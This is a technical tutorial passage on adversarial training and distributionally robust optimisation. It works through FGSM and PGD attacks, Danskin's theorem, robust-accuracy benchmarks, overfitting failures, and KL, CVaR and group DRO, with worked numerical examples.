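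A perceptual distance compares pictures using a trained network's internal responses to them. Its designers choose or adjust the network so that the distance agrees with people's judgements of similarity. The distance can be smaller for a one-pixel shift than for visible noise, but it misses differences that the network doesn't detect, and the attacker has no simple formula for keeping a changed picture within the allowed radius.

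Some strategy spaces don't require changes to be small. For example, the attacker may rotate an object to any angle in a three-dimensional scene, because people still recognise a bus or a chair in an unusual pose. Mucsányi and colleagues discuss a study in which image classifiers failed on such poses, including plausible ones that a camera could capture without an attacker.

Physical alterations are changes to the object itself, such as stickers on a stop sign, or a printed pattern that someone wears to avoid detection by a camera system. The attacker needs no access to the camera's data, which makes this threat more realistic than altered pixels. But the alteration has to work from distances and angles that the attacker doesn't control. The common approach is to maximise the average loss over random views $t$,

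$$\max_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\ell(f_\theta(t(x+\delta)),y)\big].$$

*Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) optimises an attack for the kind of view, such as rotation or a change of lighting, under which the attack works least well.

Finally, a trainer can take the union of several sets and let the attacker choose which kind of change to make.

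### The linear case

A linear classifier shows exactly how much an attacker gains from a norm ball. It answers with the sign of $w\cdot x+b$, and the right answer $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The margin $m=y(w\cdot x+b)$ is positive when the answer is right. A change $\delta$ adds $y\,w\cdot\delta$ to the margin, and the most that an attacker can subtract is the radius times the dual norm of the weights:

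$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\;y\big(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b\big)\;=\;m-\epsilon\|w\|_q,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

With the max-norm, the attacker changes every coordinate of the input by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction lowers the margin. Each change lowers the margin by $\epsilon|w_i|$, for a total of $\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. With the Euclidean norm, the attacker's best change is along the weight vector, in the direction that lowers the margin, and the margin falls by $\epsilon$ times the vector's length.

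Suppose there are 1,000 weights of size 0.01, the margin is 0.8 and the radius is 0.1.

| Norm on the change | Dual norm of the weights | Worst margin |
|---|---|---|
| Max-norm | $1000\times 0.01=10$ | $0.8-1.0=-0.2$ |
| Euclidean | $\sqrt{1000}\times 0.01\approx 0.316$ | $0.8-0.03\approx 0.77$ |
| Sum of changes ($p=1$) | $0.01$ | $0.8-0.001=0.799$ |

The max-norm attacker flips the answer and the others barely affect it, because the same radius allows the max-norm attacker a much larger change. Moving 1,000 numbers by 0.1 each produces a change of Euclidean length 3.16, and an attacker with a Euclidean radius of 3.16 would also push the margin to $-0.2$. The max-norm attacker's advantage at a fixed radius grows with the length of the input. With 4,000 weights of the same size, the damage quadruples under the max-norm but only doubles under the Euclidean norm.

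Random noise of the same size is almost harmless here. If each number goes up or down by 0.1 at random, most of the effects cancel, and the margin typically moves by about 0.03. Changing the prediction would take a move 25 times as large. The attacker succeeds by choosing the changes so that a thousand tiny effects add up, which requires knowing the signs of the weights. So ordinary data augmentation, which flips or blurs training pictures without regard to the model, is a much weaker test than an attack.

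For a linear model, unlike a neural network, the worst loss has a formula, so the trainer doesn't need to search for the worst change to each input. The usual losses fall as the margin $m$ grows, so the worst loss is the loss at $m-\epsilon\|w\|_q$, and the trainer can minimise that directly.

### The training loop

The cheapest search is a single step. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes how the loss would respond to each number in the input, then moves every number by the full radius in the direction that raises the loss:

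$$x'=x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big).$$

This finds the exact worst point for the linear classifier, but for a neural network it comes close only if the loss is nearly linear across the whole ball.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. The name comes from minimisation, although the attacker is climbing. After every step it brings the input back to the nearest permitted point, an operation called projection and written $\Pi$:

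$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{S(x)}\Big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f_\theta(x^t),y)\big)\Big).$$

Adversarial training puts this search inside the ordinary training loop:

1. Draw a batch of training examples.
2. Move each input to a random point in its norm ball.
3. Hold the weights fixed and take one step of size $\alpha$ that raises the loss.
4. Project. Under the max-norm, any number that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original value goes back to the edge of its permitted range. Colour values must also stay between black and full brightness.
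5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the attack has taken $T$ steps.
6. Hold the altered inputs fixed, compute the gradient of their average loss with respect to the weights, and update the weights.
7. Go on to the next batch and start a new attack, because the weights have changed.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a radius of 8 and seven steps of size 2, on the scale from 0 to 255. The steps cover a total distance of 14, so a colour value that starts at one end of its permitted range, which is 16 wide, can almost reach the other end. Much smaller steps would have left parts of the ball out of reach. They used one random start per attack because each example gets a new one whenever it comes up again.

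The loop also works for warps and poses. The attacker takes gradient steps on the displacement vectors or rotation angles, and the trainer needs a way to bring these back within the limits. If the image renderer provides no gradients, the attacker has to estimate them from trial changes.

### Why the gradient at the worst point is the right one

Step 6 treats the altered input as fixed, although the worst input depends on the weights and will move when they do. Danskin's theorem explains why the trainer may ignore this movement. Let

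$$\phi(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,\delta)$$

be the worst-case loss on one example. Suppose that $S$ is closed and bounded, that the gradient of $L$ with respect to $\theta$ is continuous, and that exactly one change $\delta^*$ attains the maximum. Then

$$\nabla\phi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\delta^*).$$

A small change in the weights changes the loss at $\delta^*$ and also shifts the location of the maximum. At a maximum, no permitted direction raises the loss to first order, so the shift contributes nothing to the gradient of $\phi$. The gradient therefore comes only from the change in loss at $\delta^*$, which step 6 computes.

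If several changes tie for the maximum, the theorem gives the slope of the worst-case loss in each direction the weights might move, which is the largest of the tied changes' slopes in that direction. Stepping against the gradient at one of the tied changes can raise the worst-case loss, although Mądry and colleagues wrongly state as a corollary that it always lowers it. For example, suppose the model has a single weight $\theta$, the attacker chooses $\delta$ between $-1$ and $1$, and the loss is $\theta\delta$. The worst-case loss is then $|\theta|$, and at $\theta=0$ every $\delta$ ties. If the attack returns $\delta=1$, the gradient is 1 and the trainer lowers $\theta$ to, say, $-0.1$. The attacker then switches to $\delta=-1$, and the worst-case loss rises from 0 to 0.1. Exact ties are probably rare in real networks, but near-ties cause the same problem when the trainer takes large steps.

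A more common problem is that PGD finds only a local maximum. The theorem still applies to the part of $S$ in which the point it found is the highest, so the update reduces the loss at that point. It may leave a higher peak elsewhere untouched, or raise it. Training then minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss,

$$L(\theta,\delta_{\text{found}})\;\le\;\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,\delta),$$

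and a lower bound can fall while the true value stays where it is. In particular, the network can reduce its training loss by becoming harder to search. (Defences that hide useful gradients from the attacker, known as obfuscated gradients, exploit the same weakness on purpose or by accident.)

To compare the local maxima of the loss, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images. The maxima were far apart but had nearly equal losses, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find points with much higher loss than PGD does. They acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist, and their experiment can't rule these out because PGD would miss them on every run.

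### What the loop costs

Ordinary training makes one forward and one backward pass through the network for each batch. Each attack step adds another such pair, so an attack with $T$ steps multiplies the compute per batch by about $T+1$. That factor is 2 for FGSM, which takes one step, 8 for a seven-step attack, and 41 for the 40-step attack that Mądry and colleagues used for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Total training compute may grow by more than this, since the harder task can require more passes through the data. Running the trained model takes no more compute than running any other network of its size.

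People who train large models reduce the number of PGD steps. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) describes four classifiers trained on ImageNet (more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes) with three PGD steps at a radius of 4/255. This takes about four times as much computation per batch as ordinary training.

### First results, and the role of capacity

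Mądry and colleagues trained two versions of a network on CIFAR-10, the second with layers ten times as wide. The table gives the accuracy in per cent on the 10,000 test images at a radius of 8/255.

| Network | Training | Unaltered pictures | FGSM attack | PGD attack, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Ordinary | 92.7 | 27.5 | 0.8 |
| Narrow | FGSM | 87.4 | 90.9 | 0.0 |
| Narrow | PGD | 79.4 | 51.7 | 43.7 |
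| Wide | Ordinary | 95.2 | 32.7 | 3.5 |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 |

Only PGD training protected against PGD, and accuracy still fell when the attacker searched longer. The wide network scored 50.0% against the seven-step attack it had trained on and 45.8% against a 20-step attack. On MNIST, with a radius of 0.3 for pixel values from 0 to 1, the trained network scored 93.2% against one 40-step attack and 89.3% against 20 attacks of 100 steps each.

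Making the PGD-trained network wider raised its accuracy on unaltered pictures by 7.9 points and its accuracy under attack by 2.1 points. On MNIST, the researchers started with a tiny network and kept doubling its size. The small networks learned the digits well in ordinary training, but under PGD training they gave the same answer to every picture. The researchers' explanation is that a robust classifier must separate the whole boxes around the points instead of just the points themselves, which can take a far more complicated boundary. If a model collapses to one answer, it therefore makes sense to try a larger network or a smaller radius before concluding that the method has failed.

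The MNIST network also shows how closely a solution can be tailored to the strategy space. It used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer, and each of the three had a single non-zero weight. These filters set every pixel below some threshold to zero, so small changes to dark pixels had no effect. This works well on digits that are mostly pure black and white, against an attacker who can't change a pixel by more than 0.3. It doesn't work on photographs, which may partly explain why CIFAR-10 proved so much harder.

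### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

RobustBench measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the RobustBench results for 186 models. The most recent entry is from 2024, so the leaders in this table were also the leaders in 2025.

| Benchmark | Radius | Best robust accuracy | Same model, unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
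| CIFAR-10, max-norm | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean | 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% |
| CIFAR-100, max-norm | 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% |
| ImageNet, max-norm | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% |

CIFAR-100 has the same kind of photographs as CIFAR-10 but in 100 classes. On CIFAR-10 under the max-norm, the best accuracy under attack has risen by more than 29 points since Mądry and colleagues' 45.8%, even though AutoAttack is usually a harsher test than theirs. But the best CIFAR-10 model still misclassifies a quarter of the pictures when an attacker may make changes that are hard to see. On ImageNet, *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reported 47.60% for its largest model.

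More training data has been one source of these gains. Image generators called diffusion models can supply almost any number of new labelled pictures. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) tested CIFAR-10 training with up to 50 million synthetic pictures and found that adding more helped. Using the diffusion model's internal representations as an additional training signal improved robust accuracy and accuracy on unaltered pictures for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

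Robustness also depends on scale. Bartoldson and colleagues measured how it changes with the size of the model, the number of pictures and the quality of the synthetic ones. They found that earlier leading models had used more computation than their level of robustness required. With a better balance, they reached 74% on CIFAR-10, a gain of three points. From the same measurements, they predict that robustness will rise slowly towards a ceiling of about 90%, and they conclude that scaling alone can't practically improve much on their result. Their human test makes this ceiling more plausible, since a model can't be expected to recover labels that the attack has made wrong.

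The top four models in the table all use MeanSparse, which simplifies the network's internal features after adversarial training. They lead Bartoldson and colleagues' model on CIFAR-10 by a little more than one point.

Changes to the loss function have helped too. The best-known is TRADES, which, as Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, describe it, balances accuracy on unaltered inputs against consistency between the predictions for unaltered and attacked inputs. It has the form

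$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{x'\in S(x)}D\big(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(x')\big)\Big],$$

where $D$ measures how far apart two predictions are. The attacker looks for the point where the prediction changes most, whatever the right answer is. A larger $\beta$ buys more stability at the expense of accuracy on unaltered inputs, so the trainer can set the balance openly. Among later variants, MART adapts the treatment of each example, and AWP also perturbs the network's weights during training.

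Robust accuracy does not measure how confident a model is when it is wrong. Sournac and colleagues tested many training methods on systems that may decline to answer when unsure. Several methods raised robust accuracy but made the model worse at ranking its errors as more uncertain than its correct answers. A system that relies on abstaining could therefore become less safe after switching to a model with higher robust accuracy.

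### Catastrophic overfitting

Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained networks show a failure now known as catastrophic overfitting. The wide network classified 95.1% of FGSM-attacked pictures correctly, compared with 90.3% of unaltered ones, but got every PGD-attacked picture wrong. FGSM always moves each colour value by the full radius, so it tests only the corners of the norm ball. The network can learn to classify those corners correctly but not the points between them, so an attacker can succeed by taking half a step.

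*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) compares FGSM with three one-step methods designed to avoid catastrophic overfitting. The first starts from a random point, the second uses stronger noise, and the third, the paper's own, adds no noise but uses a different norm to compute the step. The table gives robust accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

| Radius | FGSM | Random start | Stronger noise | Different norm |
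|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 74.72 | 71.47 | 73.14 | 76.14 |
| 4/255 | 61.58 | 54.85 | 59.81 | 62.12 |
| 8/255 | 0.00 | 35.77 | 41.65 | 42.43 |
| 10/255 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 22.50 | 25.89 |

At small radii the loss is close to linear across the ball, and plain FGSM does well, but it collapses somewhere between 4/255 and 8/255. With a random start it still collapses, but at a larger radius. The other two remedies may also collapse at radii larger than those in the table.

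Accuracy on unaltered pictures does not reveal a loss of robustness. At 8/255, the FGSM model had the highest accuracy of the four on unaltered pictures, 84.89%, but no robustness. The trainer should run a multi-step attack on a few held-out batches throughout training and check whether accuracy under attack suddenly falls towards zero. Better accuracy on FGSM-attacked pictures than on unaltered ones is another strong sign of the problem. If either sign appears, the usual remedy is to return to an earlier checkpoint and add attack steps. *A Light Recipe* describes a milder case, in which the largest network did worse than a smaller one under a stronger attack. Adding a second attack step during training put the largest network ahead again.

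### Robust overfitting

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* recorded robust overfitting, in which accuracy on new pictures under attack declines late in training. The decline happens because the network is learning to defend the particular examples it has seen. It is gradual, unlike the collapse seen in FGSM training. It happens even when the training attack is strong, and making that attack stronger won't cure it.

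To detect overfitting, the trainer needs to attack held-out pictures at regular intervals and compare the model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on attacked training pictures. The simplest remedy is to keep the checkpoint with the best held-out accuracy under attack instead of the last one. The pictures used for this choice must be separate from the final test set, or the reported robustness will be too high.

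More varied data also helps, and changing the loss function can too. In CIFAR-100 training with 50,000 synthetic pictures, *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) reduced the robust generalization gap from 14.32% with an earlier method to 2.51%, and raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 30.98% to 36.20%. The accuracy gain matters more, because a network that performed equally badly on training pictures and new ones would have no gap. Remedies can also interfere with each other. According to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models*, some methods aimed at robust overfitting reduce accuracy on unaltered pictures when combined with large amounts of synthetic data.

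### Training against several kinds of change

PGD training protects mainly against the type of attack it uses, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) noted. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that the worst-case gap across norms averaged 23.5 percentage points for ten CIFAR-10 models from the max-norm leaderboard. The natural response is to train on the union of several sets, but the resulting model is usually less accurate on each attack than a model that specialises in that attack.

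An invented example shows why. The right answer for each input is $+1$ or $-1$. The input has one strong number, equal to the right answer, and 100 weak numbers, each equal to 0.2 times the right answer. A dense attack may change every number by up to 0.3. A sparse attack may replace any one number with a value between $-1$ and $1$. A linear classifier puts weight $a$ on the strong number and $b$ on each weak one.

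| Classifier | Worst margin, dense attack | Worst margin, sparse attack |
|---|---|---|
| Strong number only ($a=1$, $b=0$) | 0.7 | −1.0 |
| Weak numbers only ($a=0$, $b=0.06$) | −0.6 | 1.13 |
| Both ($a=1$, $b=0.06$) | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The dense attack can reverse all the weak numbers, so the best defence against it ignores them. But the sparse attack can reverse the strong number, so the best defence against that attack relies on the weak ones. A classifier that uses both the strong and weak numbers can withstand either attack, but with a far smaller margin than a classifier designed for that attack alone. Real inputs vary, so smaller margins lead to more errors. If the dense attack can change each number by 0.4, no linear classifier withstands both attacks, although each attack can still be withstood by a different one.

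In practice the trainer runs every attack on each example and has to decide how to combine the losses. Averaging them can leave one attack poorly defended. Training only on the worst one follows the min-max objective exactly, but it can become unstable as the worst attack changes from one update to the next. Wang and colleagues use weights between these extremes. With $K$ attacks and $F_i(\theta)$ as the loss under attack $i$, the objective is

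$$\min_\theta\;\max_{w}\;\sum_{i=1}^{K}w_iF_i(\theta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\Big\|w-\frac{1}{K}\mathbf{1}\Big\|_2^2,$$

where the weights $w_i$ are never negative and add up to 1. At $\gamma=0$ all the weight goes to the worst attack, and as $\gamma$ grows the weights approach a plain average.

They tested the weighting mostly on attacks, searching for one change to a handwritten digit that fools four classifiers at once. With equal weights, the max-norm attack succeeded on 48.17% of the digits, because the two most resistant classifiers needed more weight. Adjusting the weights during the search raised this to 90.16%. When used to train against several norms, the same idea gave better robustness than earlier methods. It doesn't reduce the computation needed for the extra attacks. Three attacks of ten steps each need 30 pairs of forward and backward passes for the search and three more for the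 weight update, so a batch takes about 33 times as much computation as in ordinary training.

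## Strategy spaces that reweight the data: divergence balls and groups

An attacker can also leave every input unchanged and alter only how often each one occurs. If a hospital opens a geriatric ward, its X-ray model will receive more images of elderly patients, although the hospital might have taken any one of those images before. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) handles such shifts by making the attacker's strategy space a set of reweighted versions of the training distribution.

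Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace DRO to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand. Early strategy spaces of this kind contained every distribution with certain moments. Very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so these sets always include some that past data make implausible. In 2013 Ben-Tal and colleagues proposed instead using all distributions within an adjustable radius of a reference distribution, usually the training data. At radius zero the set contains only the reference distribution, and DRO becomes ERM.

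### Divergence balls

Let $P$ be the training distribution and $Q$ the attacker's. The ratio $r(z)=Q(z)/P(z)$ is the weight on example $z$. At $r=3$, the example occurs three times as often as in training. An $f$-divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are by averaging a convex function of the weight,

$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_P\big[f(r)\big],\qquad f(1)=0,$$

and a divergence ball contains every $Q$ with $D_f(Q\,\|\,P)\le\rho$, where $\rho$ is the radius. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, describe the attacker's options in terms of the weights alone. No weight may be negative, the weights must average 1, and $f(r)$ may average at most $\rho$. The attacker can't give weight to anything that has probability zero in training, so a disease missing from the training data stays missing. (An attacker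 who moves inputs to new places needs a different distance, such as the Wasserstein distance.)

The function $f$ sets the price of each reweighting. With $f(r)=(r-1)^2$, the Pearson divergence, the worst-case loss has a simple form as long as the radius is small enough to keep every weight positive:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]+\sqrt{\rho}\;\mathrm{sd}_P(\ell).$$

A trainer who minimises this adds a penalty for uneven losses to the average loss.

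The most common choice is $f(r)=r\log r$, which gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. On a training set of a million examples, the attacker chooses a million weights, but the KL divergence reduces this to a search over a single number.

For any $\gamma>0$, let $Q_\gamma$ be the distribution with weights

$$r_\gamma(z)=\frac{e^{\ell(z)/\gamma}}{\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\ell/\gamma}]}.$$

Writing out $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q_\gamma)$ and rearranging gives an identity that holds for every $Q$:

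$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\gamma\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\ell/\gamma}\big]-\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q_\gamma).$$

Inside the ball the first divergence is at most $\rho$, and the last one is never negative. The attacker's expected loss is therefore at most $\gamma\rho+\gamma\log\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\ell/\gamma}]$, whatever the value of $\gamma$. The attacker reaches this bound by choosing $Q_\gamma$ with the $\gamma$ that makes $\mathrm{KL}(Q_\gamma\,\|\,P)$ equal to $\rho$. So

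$$\max_{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;=\;\inf_{\gamma>0}\Big\{\gamma\rho+\gamma\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\ell/\gamma}\big]\Big\}.$$

The right-hand side is the dual problem, $\gamma$ is the dual parameter, and the second term is a log-sum-exp. If the radius is large enough for the attacker to put all the weight on the examples with the highest loss, no $\gamma$ corresponds to that radius, and the expression approaches that highest loss as $\gamma$ goes to zero.

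Suppose four equally likely examples have losses 0, 0, 0 and 1. The average loss is 0.25. At $\gamma=0.5$ the last example has the unnormalised weight $e^{2}\approx7.39$ and the others have 1 each, so the last one receives $7.39/10.39$, or 71%, of the probability. Since the other losses are zero, the expected loss rises to 0.71. The divergence of these weights from the original weights is about 0.47. The dual formula gives the same loss, $0.5\times0.468+0.5\times\log 2.597\approx0.71$.

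| Dual parameter $\gamma$ | Probability of the last example, and worst-case loss | KL radius |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 1.12 |
| towards 0 | 1 | 1.39 |

A binary search finds the $\gamma$ that matches the radius. Danskin's theorem then justifies holding the data weights fixed while updating the model. Alternatively, the trainer can fix $\gamma$ and minimise the log-sum-exp directly. Small batches underestimate the log-sum-exp on average, because the expected logarithm of a batch average is below the logarithm of the full average.

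### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss on the worst-hit share $\alpha$ of cases, is also a worst case over reweightings. Banks use it to measure a portfolio's average loss in, for example, the worst 5% of outcomes. The attacker may raise any weight up to $1/\alpha$ but no higher, which corresponds to an $f$ that is zero up to $1/\alpha$ and infinite beyond it. The attacker maximizes the average loss by giving the maximum weight to the worst share $\alpha$ of cases and none to the rest.

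The dual again has one parameter. Let $\eta$ be the price of the condition that the weights average 1. The attacker then maximises $\eta+\mathbb{E}_P[r(\ell-\eta)]$ by setting $r=1/\alpha$ wherever the loss exceeds $\eta$ and $r=0$ wherever it is lower. This gives the formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\ell)=\min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[\max(\ell-\eta,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

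For the four losses above and $\alpha=0.5$, the minimum is 0.5, at $\eta=0$, because the worst half of the cases contains one loss of 1 and one of 0. An $\alpha$ of about 0.35 would give the 0.71 of the KL example. According to Kuhn and colleagues, every coherent risk measure (one that satisfies certain axioms from finance) is a worst-case expectation over some set of distributions, provided it meets a technical continuity condition.

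A rough version of CVaR is easy to program. *Robust Debias* (Gandhi, Singh and Hegde, 2026) describes top-k DRO, which averages only the $k$ largest losses in each batch. This average is the batch's CVaR with $\alpha$ equal to $k$ divided by the batch size.

KL can give outliers very large weights. At $\gamma=0.5$, an example with loss 3 gets $e^4\approx55$ times the weight of one with loss 1. If the high-loss example is mislabelled, much of the training goes toward fitting the wrong label. CVaR caps the weight at $1/\alpha$, but a mislabelled example will still usually be among the worst cases.

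### With zero-one loss, the worst case changes nothing

Hu and colleagues proved that if the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the classifier with the lowest worst-case error over a divergence ball also has the lowest average error. Divergence balls therefore seem to offer no advantage over ordinary training in classification.

The proof idea is short. The attacker sees only two kinds of example, those the classifier gets wrong and those it gets right. Because $f$ is convex, giving all the wrong ones the same weight uses up the least radius. The worst-case error $q$ therefore depends on the average error $e$ and on nothing else about the classifier. For the KL divergence it solves

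$$q\log\frac{q}{e}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-e}=\rho.$$

At the example's radius of 0.47, an average error of 5% becomes a worst-case error of 36%, 10% becomes 48%, and 25% becomes 71%. Ranking classifiers by worst-case error gives the same order as ranking them by average error until the worst-case error reaches 100%, which happens here at an average error of about 63%. Above that, all classifiers tie on worst-case error.

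The theorem implies that a trainer who picks settings such as the regularisation strength by their worst-case error on held-out data will make the same choices as one who uses ordinary accuracy.

Zero-one loss has no useful gradient, so training uses a smooth substitute such as cross-entropy, for which the equivalence is looser. Hu and colleagues show that with unlimited data and no restriction on the model, the worst-case objective still leads to the classifier that is best for the training distribution. For limited models with a single numerical output, they show that any point where DRO training settles is also a point where ordinary training could settle with a steeper loss function. A steeper loss gives more weight to examples with high loss. DRO and ordinary training can therefore produce different classifiers, but the DRO classifier is not in general more accurate after a shift.

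Their experiments with linear classifiers on eight datasets, using a KL radius of 0.5, fit this result. In all twelve comparisons, the DRO classifier had a higher average test error than the ERM classifier, although sometimes by only 0.1 points. By the theorem, its worst-case error, which DRO is meant to reduce, was then higher too.

Regression can avoid this problem because the training loss is often the loss the user cares about. A forecast with a lower worst-case squared error is better for a user who cares about squared error, though outliers remain a danger.

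To avoid this problem in classification, Hu and colleagues propose restricting the attacker. The trainer sorts the examples into groups, and the attacker may change each group's share of the data but not the mix of examples within it. Take two classifiers that each get 10% of cases wrong. The first makes its mistakes evenly across the data. The second gets every example wrong in a minority group that makes up 10% of the data, and every other example right. An attacker who reweights single examples within a KL radius of 0.47 can raise either classifier's error to 48%. An attacker who must reweight whole groups can still raise the second classifier's error to 48%, but the first classifier's error stays at 10% because it is the same in both groups.

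The trainer has to choose the groups based on knowledge of what might shift. Hu and colleagues suggest class labels, subcategories of a class, or the time and place of collection, since data collected together are likely to become more or less common together. In their experiments, group-level DRO had a lower worst-case error over groups than ERM in eleven of the twelve comparisons and tied in the other. It usually lowered average accuracy. On a letter-recognition task with the classes as groups, the worst-case error fell from 36.6% to 22.5% while the average error rose from 14.3% to 19.3%.

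### Group DRO and its online algorithm

Group DRO drops the radius and lets the attacker choose any mixture of the groups. As with mixtures of environments, the worst one is a single group, so with $m$ groups the objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{q}\;\sum_{g=1}^{m}q_g\,\mathbb{E}_{P_g}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]\;=\;\min_\theta\;\max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{P_g}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big],$$

where $P_g$ is the distribution of group $g$ and the $q_g$ are mixture weights. The training data must have group labels. The model doesn't receive them as input, so it can run without them in deployment.

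Training only on the current worst group can be unstable, just as it can with several attacks. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, adjust the weights gradually instead. The weights start equal, and each round has four steps:

1. Pick a group $g$ at random, with equal chances for all groups, and draw one of its examples.
2. Compute the loss $\ell$ on that example and multiply the group's weight $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta_q\ell)$.
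3. Divide all the weights by their sum.
4. Update the model with $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\,q_g\nabla_\theta\ell$.

The step sizes $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ control how fast the attacker and the model change. Suppose two groups have losses that stay at 0.2 and 1.2, and $\eta_q=0.1$. After 20 draws from each group, the second group's weight is $e^{2}\approx7.4$ times the first's, or 88% of the total. In a real run, the model would also improve on the second group during these draws, and the weights would level off.

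In practice Sagawa and colleagues use batches of examples, and a run takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training with the same number of passes through the data. For convex losses, they average the models from $T$ rounds and bound the expected gap between that model's worst-group loss and the optimum. The bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$ and grows slightly faster than the number of groups. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so the evidence for them is experimental.

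A trainer can apply the weights by scaling each example's contribution to the update or by drawing more examples from the heavier groups. The choice matters in differentially private training, which protects privacy by limiting each example's contribution and adding noise. If a group makes up 1% of the data and has half the total weight, scaling multiplies its examples' contributions by 50, but the limit may undo this increase. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert, 2026) presents a method that draws more examples from heavily weighted groups and adapts the limit to how often it samples each group. The method reached a higher worst-group accuracy than earlier private methods without lowering average accuracy.

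### Why large networks need strong regularisation

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three tasks in which an irrelevant feature usually predicts the right answer. Each combination of answer and irrelevant feature forms a group, which makes four groups for each of the two picture tasks and six for the sentence task. In Waterbirds, a dataset they made by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognise blond hair, and blond men make up 1,387 of 162,770 training pictures. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Words such as "never" are much more common in the contradictions, and the smallest group has 1,521 of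 206,175 examples.

The table gives test accuracy in the worst group, in per cent. The strong penalty is a penalty on large weights, 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual one. Early stopping means one pass through the pictures instead of 50 or 300, and three passes through the sentences instead of 20.

| Task | Regularisation | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0 | 76.9 |
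| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With standard regularisation, group DRO gained nothing on CelebA and almost nothing on MultiNLI. The networks were large enough to memorise the training data, and even the worst group had a training accuracy of at least 99%. When the training loss is close to zero in every group, the attacker cannot raise it much by reweighting the groups. The errors appear only on new examples. A network can memorise the 56 training images of waterbirds on land and still rely on the background to classify new images.

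Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO does no better than ERM in this regime, but it gains 17 points in their own Waterbirds results. Two models that both fit the training data perfectly can still differ on new data because they reached that fit in different ways.

Strong regularisation stops the network from memorising every training example, so accuracy on one group has to be traded off against accuracy on another. Under ERM, accuracy then falls on the small group. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, ERM's worst-group training accuracy was only 36%, while group DRO's was 97.5%. Regularisation also narrows the gap between training and test accuracy, so most of group DRO's advantage carries over to new pictures. Group DRO's average test accuracy was never more than 3 points below that of ERM with the same regularisation.

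The rows of the table overstate group DRO's advantage over ERM, because the settings in which ERM scores 6.7% are a poor choice for anyone concerned with the worst group. When each method uses its best setting, group DRO beats ERM by 26 points on Waterbirds, 47 on CelebA and 12 on MultiNLI. The kind of regularization that works also depends on the network. A stronger penalty did not help the language model used for MultiNLI, but early stopping did.

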